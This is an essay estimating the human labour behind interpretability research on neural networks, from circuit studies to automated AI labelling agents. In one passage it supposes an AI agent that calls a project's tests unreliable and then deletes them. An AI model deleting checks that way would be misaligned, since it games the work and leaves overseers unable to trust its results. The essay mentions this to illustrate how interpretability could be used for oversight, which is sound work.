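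The paper has five authors, but there seems to be no public figure for the hours they spent. Later work shows that their success did not make related problems easy. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work to other mathematical groups, and points out that the wave-based account is specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) looked at subtraction, multiplication and polynomials. It describes exact analysis of those circuits as challenging because not every operation has a known formula to look for. It relies instead on statistics about the waves in the weights. Knowing the trigonometry beforehand was a big advantage with addition, and a team studying how a language model writes an apology would have no similar formula to start from.

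### Who gets the drink?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, which was trained on ordinary text. All five authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and one was also at UC Berkeley. One of the five, Buck Shlegeris, says in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, that Wang came up with the idea and that his own contribution was telling Wang to find "the biggest circuit ever".

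They chose a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets this right about 80% of the time. The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and researchers can produce any number of prompts by changing the names, places and objects.

The explanation involves 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, in seven main classes. Some heads detect that John has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to suppress John as an answer. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. The team found the heads by intervening in the model's activations and following the effects. Software has since partly automated this search.

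Wang and colleagues assessed the circuit in three ways. They measured faithfulness by comparing the circuit's performance with the whole model's. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from both. Performance should fall equally in both if the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. To test minimality, they looked for heads the circuit didn't need. They concluded that the results supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

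One serious gap in the explanation appeared when the researchers removed the influence of the heads that seemed mainly responsible for the answer and the model still did nearly as well as before. According to Redwood Research, other heads changed their behaviour to compensate, and the researchers did not know why or how.

The circuit explains only one sentence pattern. It does not explain what the same 26 heads do when GPT-2 small writes other text, or why the model gets one prompt in five wrong. Researchers still use the task to study such questions, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines the failures. As with modular addition, there seems to be no public record of how many hours the original project took.

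### A model with 70 billion parameters

Results on small models don't show whether these methods work on large ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues tested the methods on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the options are (A) Rome, (B) Paris, (C) Madrid and (D) Berlin. The model has to identify Paris as the answer and then convert "Paris" into "B". They investigated only the conversion, so they didn't have to explain how Chinchilla identifies the capital of France.

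The techniques for finding the relevant parts carried over well. The researchers used logit attribution, which measures how much each component directly raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. They also used patching and looked at which earlier tokens each attention head read from. Together, these methods narrowed the search to a small set of attention heads and other components that produce the answer letter.

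Explaining what those heads do was harder. An attention head compares a list of numbers at the current position, called a query, with lists at earlier positions, called keys. It then copies information, called a value, from the positions that match. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could greatly compress all of these lists of numbers without making the heads any worse at ordinary multiple-choice questions. This was promising because it left much less to interpret. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item".

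When the researchers randomised the letters labelling the options, their account only partly explained what the heads did. If the heads relied only on an item's place in the list, they should find Paris in the same way when the options are labelled Q, F, X and M, because it is still the second item. The heads presumably use something else as well, perhaps connected with the familiar letters.

So the model's size was not an obstacle to locating the parts, which is mostly a matter of computing. The hard part was explaining what the parts meant in a way that still held when the prompt changed. A bigger team could have tried more hypotheses, but the study does not show how many it would have needed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its interpretability team's later shift from ambitious reverse engineering to practical safety problems, with progress measured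 on test tasks.

### REMIX

These projects all relied on small teams. In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research tried something closer to the labour argument's scenario, a month-long programme called REMIX in which a larger group would explain model behaviours in parallel. Applicants needed to know programming and mathematics but didn't need experience in interpretability. Redwood planned to train participants on its software for a week, then have them investigate behaviours in small models and criticise one another's findings. It wanted research results and potential employees. It also wanted practice at running large collaborations, because it thought a huge joint project on AI safety might one day be useful.

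Redwood's theory was that nobody had done this before because there was no agreed standard of evidence. Without one, a large group of newcomers would produce many explanations that nobody could trust, and experienced researchers would have to check them all. Redwood thought it had solved much of this problem with causal scrubbing, a method that turns an explanation into a long series of automatic tests. The tests cannot prove that an explanation is right, but they can show that it is wrong, which would save a lot of reviewing.

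It is hard to say what REMIX achieved, because there seems to be no public tally of its participants, their hours, or how many of their explanations held up. Its organisers were losing confidence in the approach at the time. In the podcast, Greenblatt says that they were already much more pessimistic before it started. Shlegeris remembers wondering during a week's break in the middle whether mechanistic interpretability made sense, and becoming more and more sceptical.

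One reason was the results of causal scrubbing. Redwood applied it to various explanations people had proposed over the years, and Shlegeris says the scores were "pretty unimpressive". Another was an unpublished project by Greenblatt. Most researchers picked behaviours that looked easy to explain, but he picked one because it mattered to the model's performance: how it predicts whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. The models had only two to four layers. Greenblatt broke the prediction down into the effects of single words, then pairs, then larger combinations, and read a lot of web text to see what each term did.

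Greenblatt found many small rules, such as one that gave a word more weight if it began with a capital letter and another that subtracted part of that effect. He could list many of them, but he found no clear way to write them all down, and no way to reproduce the model's predictions from them except by training another model. This is the most worrying result in this history for anyone who hopes to explain a whole model by hand, because most of what a language model does may be more like choosing between "is" and "was" than like finding Mary. However, the result is one researcher's recollection of unpublished work, and Greenblatt says that his methods may have operated at the wrong level of abstraction and that the findings might not fully transfer to larger models.

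Greenblatt and Shlegeris both now think that Redwood should not have worked on interpretability at all, although Shlegeris believes such research may be worthwhile for other reasons. Their reasons concern the quality of the explanations, not the number of people. Greenblatt says of research in general that projects often slow down when too many people have to wait for one another, but Shlegeris replies that working in parallel helped on a later project. REMIX therefore gives very little evidence about what happens when an organisation adds people.

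### Labour and coverage

| Effort | Known labour | What it explained |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | "Thousands of hours" by March 2020 | About 3,000 of 10,000 neurons by 2021, to varying depths |
| Curve circuit | Months, mainly two people | Ten of those neurons, with a circuit of about 50,000 parameters |
| Modular addition | None known; five authors | The algorithm for a tiny network's only task |
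| Indirect object identification | None known; five authors | 26 of 144 attention heads, on one sentence pattern |
| Chinchilla | None known | Part of how the model turns a known answer into a letter |
| REMIX | One month; number of people unknown | No public tally known |

Only InceptionV1 allows even a crude estimate, and the result depends almost entirely on how well one wants to understand each neuron. At one hour per neuron, GPT-2 XL would take 171 person-years, as estimated earlier. At the 90 hours I assumed for each curve detector, it would take more than 15,000. One hour per neuron is in line with the InceptionV1 average, but it produces something like a label with some supporting evidence. Ninety hours produces a circuit that someone can rebuild, though the rebuilt curve circuit left out related neurons and lost the original's tolerance of colour.

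Both rates could be misleading. The time spent on curves includes inventing techniques that a later team could reuse, but curves are an easy subject, because anyone can draw thousands of them and know exactly what is in each picture. The other teams also chose convenient subjects, such as a sum with a known formula or a sentence with a one-word answer. Teams are less likely to publish difficult cases like "is" and "was", so the published record probably understates the effort required.

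We also can't put the results on one scale, because the teams explained different things: 30% of a network's neurons, 18% of a model's attention heads, and one algorithm. The 18% is too high as a measure of how much of GPT-2 small was explained, because Wang and colleagues explained what those heads do on only one type of sentence. To learn how labour grows with model size, someone would have to record the hours it takes to explain the same behaviour to the same standard in a small model and a large one, which none of these teams did.

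## How much labour have better tools saved?

Much of the manual work on circuits consisted of changing one part of a model, running the model again, checking the output and repeating this for the next part. Since 2023, software has automated most of this work, and other tools have let researchers study parts that are easier to understand than neurons. How much labour this saves depends on what work people still have to do with each tool.

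### Finding a circuit automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for a circuit. The researchers did part of the work at Redwood Research and say it would not have been possible without support from the REMIX programme, so REMIX had at least one lasting result.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" describes the usual workflow of circuit researchers. A researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that show it, and decides how to measure success and how finely to divide the model, for instance into attention heads or single neurons. The researcher then does many rounds of patching to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need, and tries to work out what the remaining parts do. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching.

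One of the test prompts was "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The researcher also supplies altered prompts that don't favour later years. ACDC starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it overwrites one incoming connection at a time with its value from an altered prompt and measures how far the predictions have moved from the original model's. If the extra movement is below a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and the deletions so far have moved the predictions by 0.10. ACDC deletes the next connection if cutting it raises the figure to 0.11, but keeps it if cutting it raises the figure to 0.15.

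On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the task with John, Mary and the drink, it took eight minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip and found nine attention heads that could do the task by themselves. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

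ACDC found only nine of the 26 heads in the manual circuit, and the ones it missed included important heads that push against the right answer. Lowering the threshold recovered these, but also added many heads that were not in the manual circuit. Someone then has to decide whether ACDC was wrong to include each extra head or the researchers had overlooked it, and Conmy and colleagues admit that the manual circuits are not fully reliable.

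Choosing the settings also takes human judgement, because a researcher who doesn't yet know the circuit can't tell which setting to trust. On two tiny networks built to run known algorithms, ACDC found the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros but did poorly when it used values from altered prompts. On a task about Python documentation, zeros gave far worse results.

Later methods are faster because they don't run the model separately for each connection. Attribution patching, the approximation mentioned earlier, estimates the effect of a patch like this:

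estimated effect = (original activation − altered activation) × slope

The slope is how quickly the measure of success changes as the activation changes, and one backward pass gives the slopes for the whole model. If an activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and the slope is 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.4. The estimate is wrong when the true relationship is curved. Even so, Syed, Rager and Conmy reported later in 2023 that the method outperformed ACDC (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*).

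This extra speed mainly saves computing time. Eight minutes was already short compared with the time a person needs to understand nine attention heads, and neither method explains what the heads do. In the Python task, one head does two different jobs at different places in the text. The researchers who studied it by hand had noticed this, but ACDC's output alone doesn't show it.

### Splitting activations into features

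Attention heads and neurons often do several unrelated things, so a map of the connections between them can still be hard to read. Sparse autoencoders provide different parts to study. An encoder turns a model's activations into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain. In a basic version, training minimises this quantity:

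loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature values

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how heavily the loss penalises active features. Without that penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations by combining many features that mean nothing individually.

The network that stores dog, cat and giraffe in two numbers shows how the penalty helps. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. If the picture contains only a dog, the autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with a dog value of 1, or with a dog value of 2 and values of 1 for cat and giraffe. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first, where only the dog value is above zero. The best dog value is slightly lower, at 0.95, because the resulting error of 0.0025 is smaller than the reduction in the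 penalty. This underestimation of features is called shrinkage, and later designs try to correct it.

Researchers scaled the method up quickly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, training dictionaries of up to about 131,000 features and concentrating on one with 4,096. A year later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It reported that, with well-chosen settings, the loss fell approximately as a power law in computing, so each tenfold increase in computing reduced the loss by about the same percentage. The loss measures how well a few features rebuild the activations, not how well anybody understands the features.

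A feature with one meaning should take less time to label than a neuron with five, and sparse autoencoders have found features, such as the missing curve detectors, that nobody could see in single neurons. But there are many more features to label. At one hour each, 34 million features would take nearly 19,000 person-years, and at one minute each they would still take 315. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never activated in the text the researchers checked, which leaves about 12 million. Labelling on this scale is only practical if AI systems do most of it.

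### Attribution graphs

A dictionary of features does not show how one feature affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to trace the features that led a model to produce one token on one prompt.

The team first built a replacement model. They trained a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the output of the original model's neurons using sparse features, then replaced the neurons with those features. One feature can contribute to all later layers, which shortens the explanation. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders that handled each layer separately produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer.

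Training the transcoder takes a lot of computing time at the start. For Google's Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Sixteen chips could do the larger job in ten days. Researchers can then use the same transcoder on any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software, *circuit-tracer*, for doing this on models with public weights. It produces the graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to see what happens, so an outside researcher with a ready-made transcoder can skip most of the engineering.

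Anthropic's best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time, in a test that excluded prompts where the original was wrong or most confident. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fixes which tokens the attention heads read from. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may reach it in a different way.

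Fixing these things also makes the arithmetic simple. The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them, and the influences on a feature add up. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". If a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 2, and its weight to a feature for outputting D is 0.5, it contributes 1. The software works backwards from the output, calculating these contributions for every active feature.

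Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The software prunes the graph by keeping the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the most important connections between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.

A person then interprets the pruned graph, which often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. For the "DAG" prompt, the researchers read examples of text that activated each feature, wrote labels and merged similar features by hand. For example, they merged three features that responded to different forms of the word "digital", because only the initial D mattered for this prompt. None of the methods they tried for automating this grouping was good enough. They also found their own labels generally more reliable than those from their automated system.

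They then tested the explanation by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features deal with the last digit of the answer and others with its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the last digit was wrong but the size was still about right. The team also found that features are easy to mislabel. They plotted each feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the plots showed that some labels based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any answer ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't list every possible harmful request in the same way, so similar mistakes about refusals would be much harder to catch.

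For some prompts, this work produces very little. The original graphs don't explain why attention heads read from particular tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it answered "B". The graph traced this to the "B" beside 1945 but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues had studied a similar problem in Chinchilla two years earlier, using methods that did examine attention. When a request for malicious code was written in scrambled letters, error nodes made up almost all of the graph over the scrambled text, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

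Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to attention later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head compares two positions in the text, so explaining it involves pairs of features. With about 100 active features at each position, every two positions have 10,000 possible pairs, so people have more to sort through.

Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs take considerable time and effort to understand. According to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of notes on this research, about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. That figure is second-hand, but it shows why any estimate of labour should include the failures. If a researcher spent three hours on each graph and one graph in four was satisfying, each good explanation would take 12 hours on average.

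### Models trained to be easier to read

Another way to save labour is to train a model to have simpler circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small language model's weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron could connect to only a few others. This discourages the model from spreading one feature across many neurons, because doing so uses more of its limited connections.

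They tested the models on simple tasks in Python code. In one, the model must close a piece of text with the type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. A person can follow this circuit from start to finish. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

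But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. That may be acceptable for a small research model, but no developer is likely to train a leading model this way. If an ordinary training run cost $100 million, even a 100-fold increase would raise the cost to $10 billion. Another problem is that the sparse model being explained is not the model people use. The OpenAI team tried to address this by training connections between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, but described those results as preliminary.

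Barez and colleagues group weight-sparse training with other attempts to build interpretability into a model, including training that makes attention sparse. These methods could save a lot of work on future models if they became cheap enough, but they help much less when a team has to explain a model that is already trained.

### Reading words from a model's activations

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say, now or later, and needs neither a dictionary nor a new model.

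The lens depends on how small changes in activations affect the model's output. Suppose increasing one number in an activation by 1 raises the score for the word "seven" by 0.8 on one prompt, 0.4 on another and 0.6 on a third. The average effect is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues averaged such effects over 1,000 prompts and over positions in the text to get one table of numbers for each layer. Averaging removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation, the software multiplies it by the table for that layer, converts the result into a score for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, and lists the highest-scoring ones.

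This saves labour at two stages. The tables require only 1,000 prompts, whereas Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on about 16 billion tokens. Nobody has to label the results either, because they are already words. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", though none of these words appeared in what the model was writing.

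The words also seem to affect what the model does. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, it named soccer. When they replaced the soccer direction in its activations with the one for rugby, it named rugby instead. Across many such swaps, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then split the model's activations for various concepts into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

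The lens now gives people a quick way to see what a model is considering, but it covers only a small part of the model. The portion it can express never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. In its basic form, it shows only concepts that fit in a single token. When the portion it can express was suppressed, models could still write fluently and understand their input, but they struggled with more complex reasoning.

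In another test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a suitable adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens unless the researchers asked about the part of speech. The model was evidently using a grammatical rule that the lens did not show. The lens may well also miss how a model chooses between "is" and "was", which is Greenblatt's problem. Even when the lens shows "nine" and then "seven", it does not show which neurons or attention heads did the subtraction. A researcher would still need to find and explain a circuit to learn that.

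### What became cheaper

The time needed to find a feature has fallen furthest. The estimates for Gemma 2 are 3,844 hours of computing for 5 million features, or less than three seconds of chip time each. The curve detectors may have taken 90 person-hours per neuron, but that work produced an explanation that the team had tested in several ways and used to rebuild the circuit, while the computing for Gemma 2 produces features without labels.

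Explaining a single prompt has also become much easier. Wang and colleagues had to design their own experiments to discover which attention heads led the model to predict "Mary". A researcher can now type a sentence into a browser and get a graph of the features that contributed to the model's next word. Reading the graph, grouping the features and testing the result still take a person considerable time.

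There seems to be no published comparison of the hours that the same explanation takes with and without these tools, so the labour saved in explaining a behaviour is harder to estimate. The saving depends on how much of the original work was searching. Suppose a project takes 400 hours, with 150 spent finding the circuit, 200 understanding its parts and 50 checking. If software reduced the search to nothing, the project would still take 250 hours. To halve the total, the tools would also have to save time on understanding or checking.

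Explanations of single prompts are also hard to combine into an explanation of a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. A researcher who understood one of the twelve graphs would therefore find unfamiliar features in the others, even though the model produced the same word each time.

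In the earlier calculation for the whole of GPT-2 XL, these tools would reduce the hours needed for each part and each connection but greatly increase the number of parts. Ameisen and colleagues could in principle read the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights, without choosing a prompt, but they found most of these connections hard to understand. Millions of features share the same channels, and many pairs have large connecting weights even though they are never active together. They had more success when they restricted the analysis to the features involved in adding two numbers.

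### From one token to a long task

An attribution graph explains one token, and language models now do jobs that involve many thousands. At three hours per graph, explaining every token in a 2,000-token reply would take 6,000 hours, or more than three person-years. An AI agent that works on a software project for an afternoon might produce 100,000 tokens, which would take 167 person-years to explain at the same rate.

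Most of those graphs would be a waste of time, since many tokens are punctuation or the obvious end of a word. A team could choose the few that matter, such as the point where an agent decides to delete a file, but the important decision may have come much earlier. Each graph treats all the text before its token as given, including text the model wrote itself. If the agent wrote "the tests are unreliable" on page two and deleted them on page thirty, a graph for the deletion might lead back to that sentence. Explaining why the agent wrote the sentence would take another graph, which might lead to something earlier still.

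The Jacobian lens is more practical for long texts because software can apply it to every token. Applying it to 100,000 tokens at 25 layers would produce 2.5 million short lists of words. Searching the lists for a word like "trick" would be easy, but someone would have to know which words to look for and then work out what the model was doing when they appeared.

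## Can AI systems do the explaining?

Even with the best of these tools, people still have to label the features, group them and test the result. AI systems might take over those jobs too. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies wouldn't get afterimages from the work, as Cammarata did after hundreds of curves. If the copies did the work well enough, the developer would pay for computing instead of most of the person-years in the GPT-2 XL estimate.

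### GPT-4 labels GPT-2 XL

OpenAI made the first large attempt in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The company used GPT-4, then its best model, to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata launched the effort, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that activated it strongly, with the activation written beside each token, and produced a short description such as "days of the week". In a separate step, GPT-4 used only this description to predict the neuron's activation at every token in some other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 if they are unrelated.

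A description that captures only half of what a neuron does gets a mediocre score. Suppose a ten-token passage contains "Monday" and "benzene", and the neuron's activation is 10 on each of those tokens and 0 on the rest. Given the description "days of the week", GPT-4 guesses 10 for "Monday" and 0 for everything else. It is right about nine of the ten tokens, but the correlation between its guesses and the real activations is only 0.67.

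Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023, or about 5,200. Their descriptions scored above 0.7, meaning that the guesses accounted for roughly half of the variation in the activations.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the low success rate partly to neurons that match no human concept and partly to polysemantic neurons. But a low score didn't show that a neuron was unintelligible, because the score also depended on GPT-4. GPT-4 might have described a simple neuron badly because it saw only a few passages, or described it well and then guessed the neuron's activations badly.

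A high score doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning, either. *DUNE* (2026), a paper about splitting neurons into simpler parts, examines three neurons in a small Gemma model. One responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet an automatic scorer gave its description 0.93. Another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and its description got 0.79. These scores may not be on the same scale as OpenAI's. "Everyday prose" covers so much text that a vague description could easily score well.

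Some researchers replaced the written description with a graph of the token sequences that activate a neuron. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, this explained many more neurons, but it worked only on an uncommon type of model designed to have cleaner neurons, and its accuracy fell in the later layers.

OpenAI's method is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals, offers a modified version that runs on gpt-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models. A recent label describes a neuron as detecting "information about share certificates and ownership documentation". Labels like this are presumably cheap. At one cent each, labelling all of GPT-2 XL would cost about $3,000, and at a dollar each, about $307,000, which is still far less than 171 person-years of salaries. The weakness of the 2023 experiment was the quality of the labels.

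### Agents that run their own experiments

GPT-4 had to work from the passages the software gave it. A person who suspected that a neuron detected days of the week would also test it on months, and perhaps on "Monday" as a surname. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), from MIT, introduced MAIA, an AI agent that can run such tests on image models. In *Reverse-Engineering the AI Mind*, helioxpodcast says MAIA shows that a model that handles both images and text can design its own experiments to find out what a neuron responds to.

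MAIA starts with the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly and forms a hypothesis about what activates it. It can then generate new images or edit existing ones, run them through the network, and revise the hypothesis. Suppose the top photographs all show men in ties. MAIA could generate a tie on a table and a man with an open collar. If only the tie activates the neuron, MAIA can drop the man from its hypothesis.

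The MIT researchers tested MAIA partly on synthetic neurons that they had built to respond to chosen things, so they knew the right answers. They found its descriptions comparable to those written by human experts. Checking descriptions against known answers is a better test than asking whether they sound plausible, but this test covers only what activates a single neuron. The curve team spent much of its time studying the weights that produced the response, which such descriptions leave out.

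Language-model researchers have since built similar loops. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the job among several agents, which propose hypotheses, separate a neuron's mixed meanings into simpler ones and refine the wording, using the neuron's activations as feedback. On three open-source language models, its explanations matched the activations better than explanations written in a single pass. For the neuron in the example above, the system could write "days of the week, and chemicals", which would raise the score from 0.67 to 1. But the neuron would still have two meanings, so anyone tracing a circuit through it would have to work out which one mattered on a given prompt.

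Circuit Oracle is a 2026 system for reading attribution graphs, the later step that took Ameisen and colleagues so much time. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and groups of sub-agents trace the influences back through the graph. According to helioxpodcast, it also flags predictions that depend on something spurious, hidden or concerning. If it works reliably, it would save people from reading hundreds of nodes for every prompt. But it can't recover what the graph leaves out, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 1945 as the year the Second World War ended.

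There seems to be no public figure for what one explanation costs with MAIA or Circuit Oracle. The closest is "a $1000/Month ML Research Agent", a phrase in the full title of Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. That is far less than a researcher's salary, but the cost per correct explanation depends on how many are correct. If such an agent produced 100 explanations a month and 50 were correct, each correct one would cost $20 in agent time. If a person then spent an hour checking each of the 100, each correct one would also take two hours of human work, which would cost much more than $20.

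Agents also make some of the same mistakes as people. helioxpodcast lists confirmation bias, tunnel vision and a tendency to treat a question as settled after a single supporting result. It also describes recent agents that "sleep" between sessions, condensing what they have learned while keeping an unaltered record of every experiment. A person could use that record to check whether the condensed version left out results that didn't fit.

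### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on the company's website. He claims that people and AI systems can already understand most neurons, and that he and others misread the evidence for superposition.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, used it in 2020 to show that a neuron could mix unrelated concepts. In *I Can See Everything*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of looking at the familiar grid of images again and asking, for a few seconds, what one thing they might have in common. Cammarata decided it was a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it.

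He says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose or shape that cars, dogs and other objects share. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before. If he is right, experts missed something visible in the pictures they were looking at, despite thousands of hours of careful work. A larger team making the same assumptions would probably have missed it too.

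The V shape explains more than "cats and cars" did, because it also covers the pool table and the train. But Cammarata found it by looking at the answers, and Olah's warning about fitting stories to a pattern after the fact applies here too. A stronger test, modeled on the work on curve detectors, would be to draw thousands of plain Vs at different angles and sizes and check whether the neuron responds to them about as strongly as it does to cats. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This claim is more modest than calling it a V-shape neuron, because it allows that a drawn V might activate the neuron only weakly.

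### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first learns one pattern, then related ones, and can go on to learn patterns related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things.

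Under recursive generalization, meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so a researcher has some hope of working out the connection. Superposition would instead group meanings because they seldom appear together, like dog, cat and giraffe in the toy network. Researchers could try to tell which explanation is right by examining copies of a model saved during training. If Cammarata is right, the "iy" neuron should respond to the letters first and to the phrase later, and the order in which other neurons pick up their meanings should make sense too.

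He does not rule out superposition altogether, and lists it as one possible reason for a confusing neuron, along with poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly because of their design or training data. In one large language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found words with "pr" in both.

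AI systems could help here because a modern language model can read both Bengali and Base64, which few interpretability researchers can do. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, says that AI agents could do much of this analysis at very large scale. It gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated but are all produced in Italy.

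The Italian example also shows the danger that a language model asked to find a connection will nearly always offer one, since almost any five things have something in common. A simple control would be to shuffle together examples from several unrelated neurons and ask the same judges for the one main meaning. If they found a convincing answer for 40% of these mixed sets, finding one for 70% of the real neurons would be far less impressive. Cammarata took a similar precaution in 2020, when he sorted the curve images blind.

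### From 1.7% to 70% and 90%

Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, took a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of them had one main meaning. Sampling makes this figure uncertain by about four percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.04

Here 0.7 is the share with one main meaning, 0.3 is the remainder, and 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true share in about 95% of such samples. If the judgements are right, the share for the whole model is probably between 66% and 74%. This range accounts only for chance in which neurons were sampled. If a tenth of the neurons he counted as having one main meaning really had several, the figure would be 63%, and a bigger sample would not reveal the mistake.

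The share of neurons counted as understood rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 70% in 2026, but the increase can't simply be credited to AI progress because the two figures measure different things. In 2023, a neuron passed if GPT-4 could predict its activations well enough from a description GPT-4 had written. In 2026, a neuron passed if it seemed to have one main meaning, and Cammarata allows for small offshoots and some unexplained weak activations. A neuron that responded equally to "diy" and "do it yourself" could fail the 2023 test if its description mentioned only the letters "iy". That description would score about as badly as "days of the week" did for a neuron that responded to "Monday" and "benzene". In 2026, the "diy" neuron could pass as having one meaning with an offshoot.

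Some of the increase probably comes from better AI, because current models should write better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Someone could measure how much by giving the same 500 neurons to a current model and scoring its descriptions by the 2023 method. thezvi makes a similar complaint about people who compare the 1.7% with Cammarata's figure of 90%, which comes from a different model and a different test.

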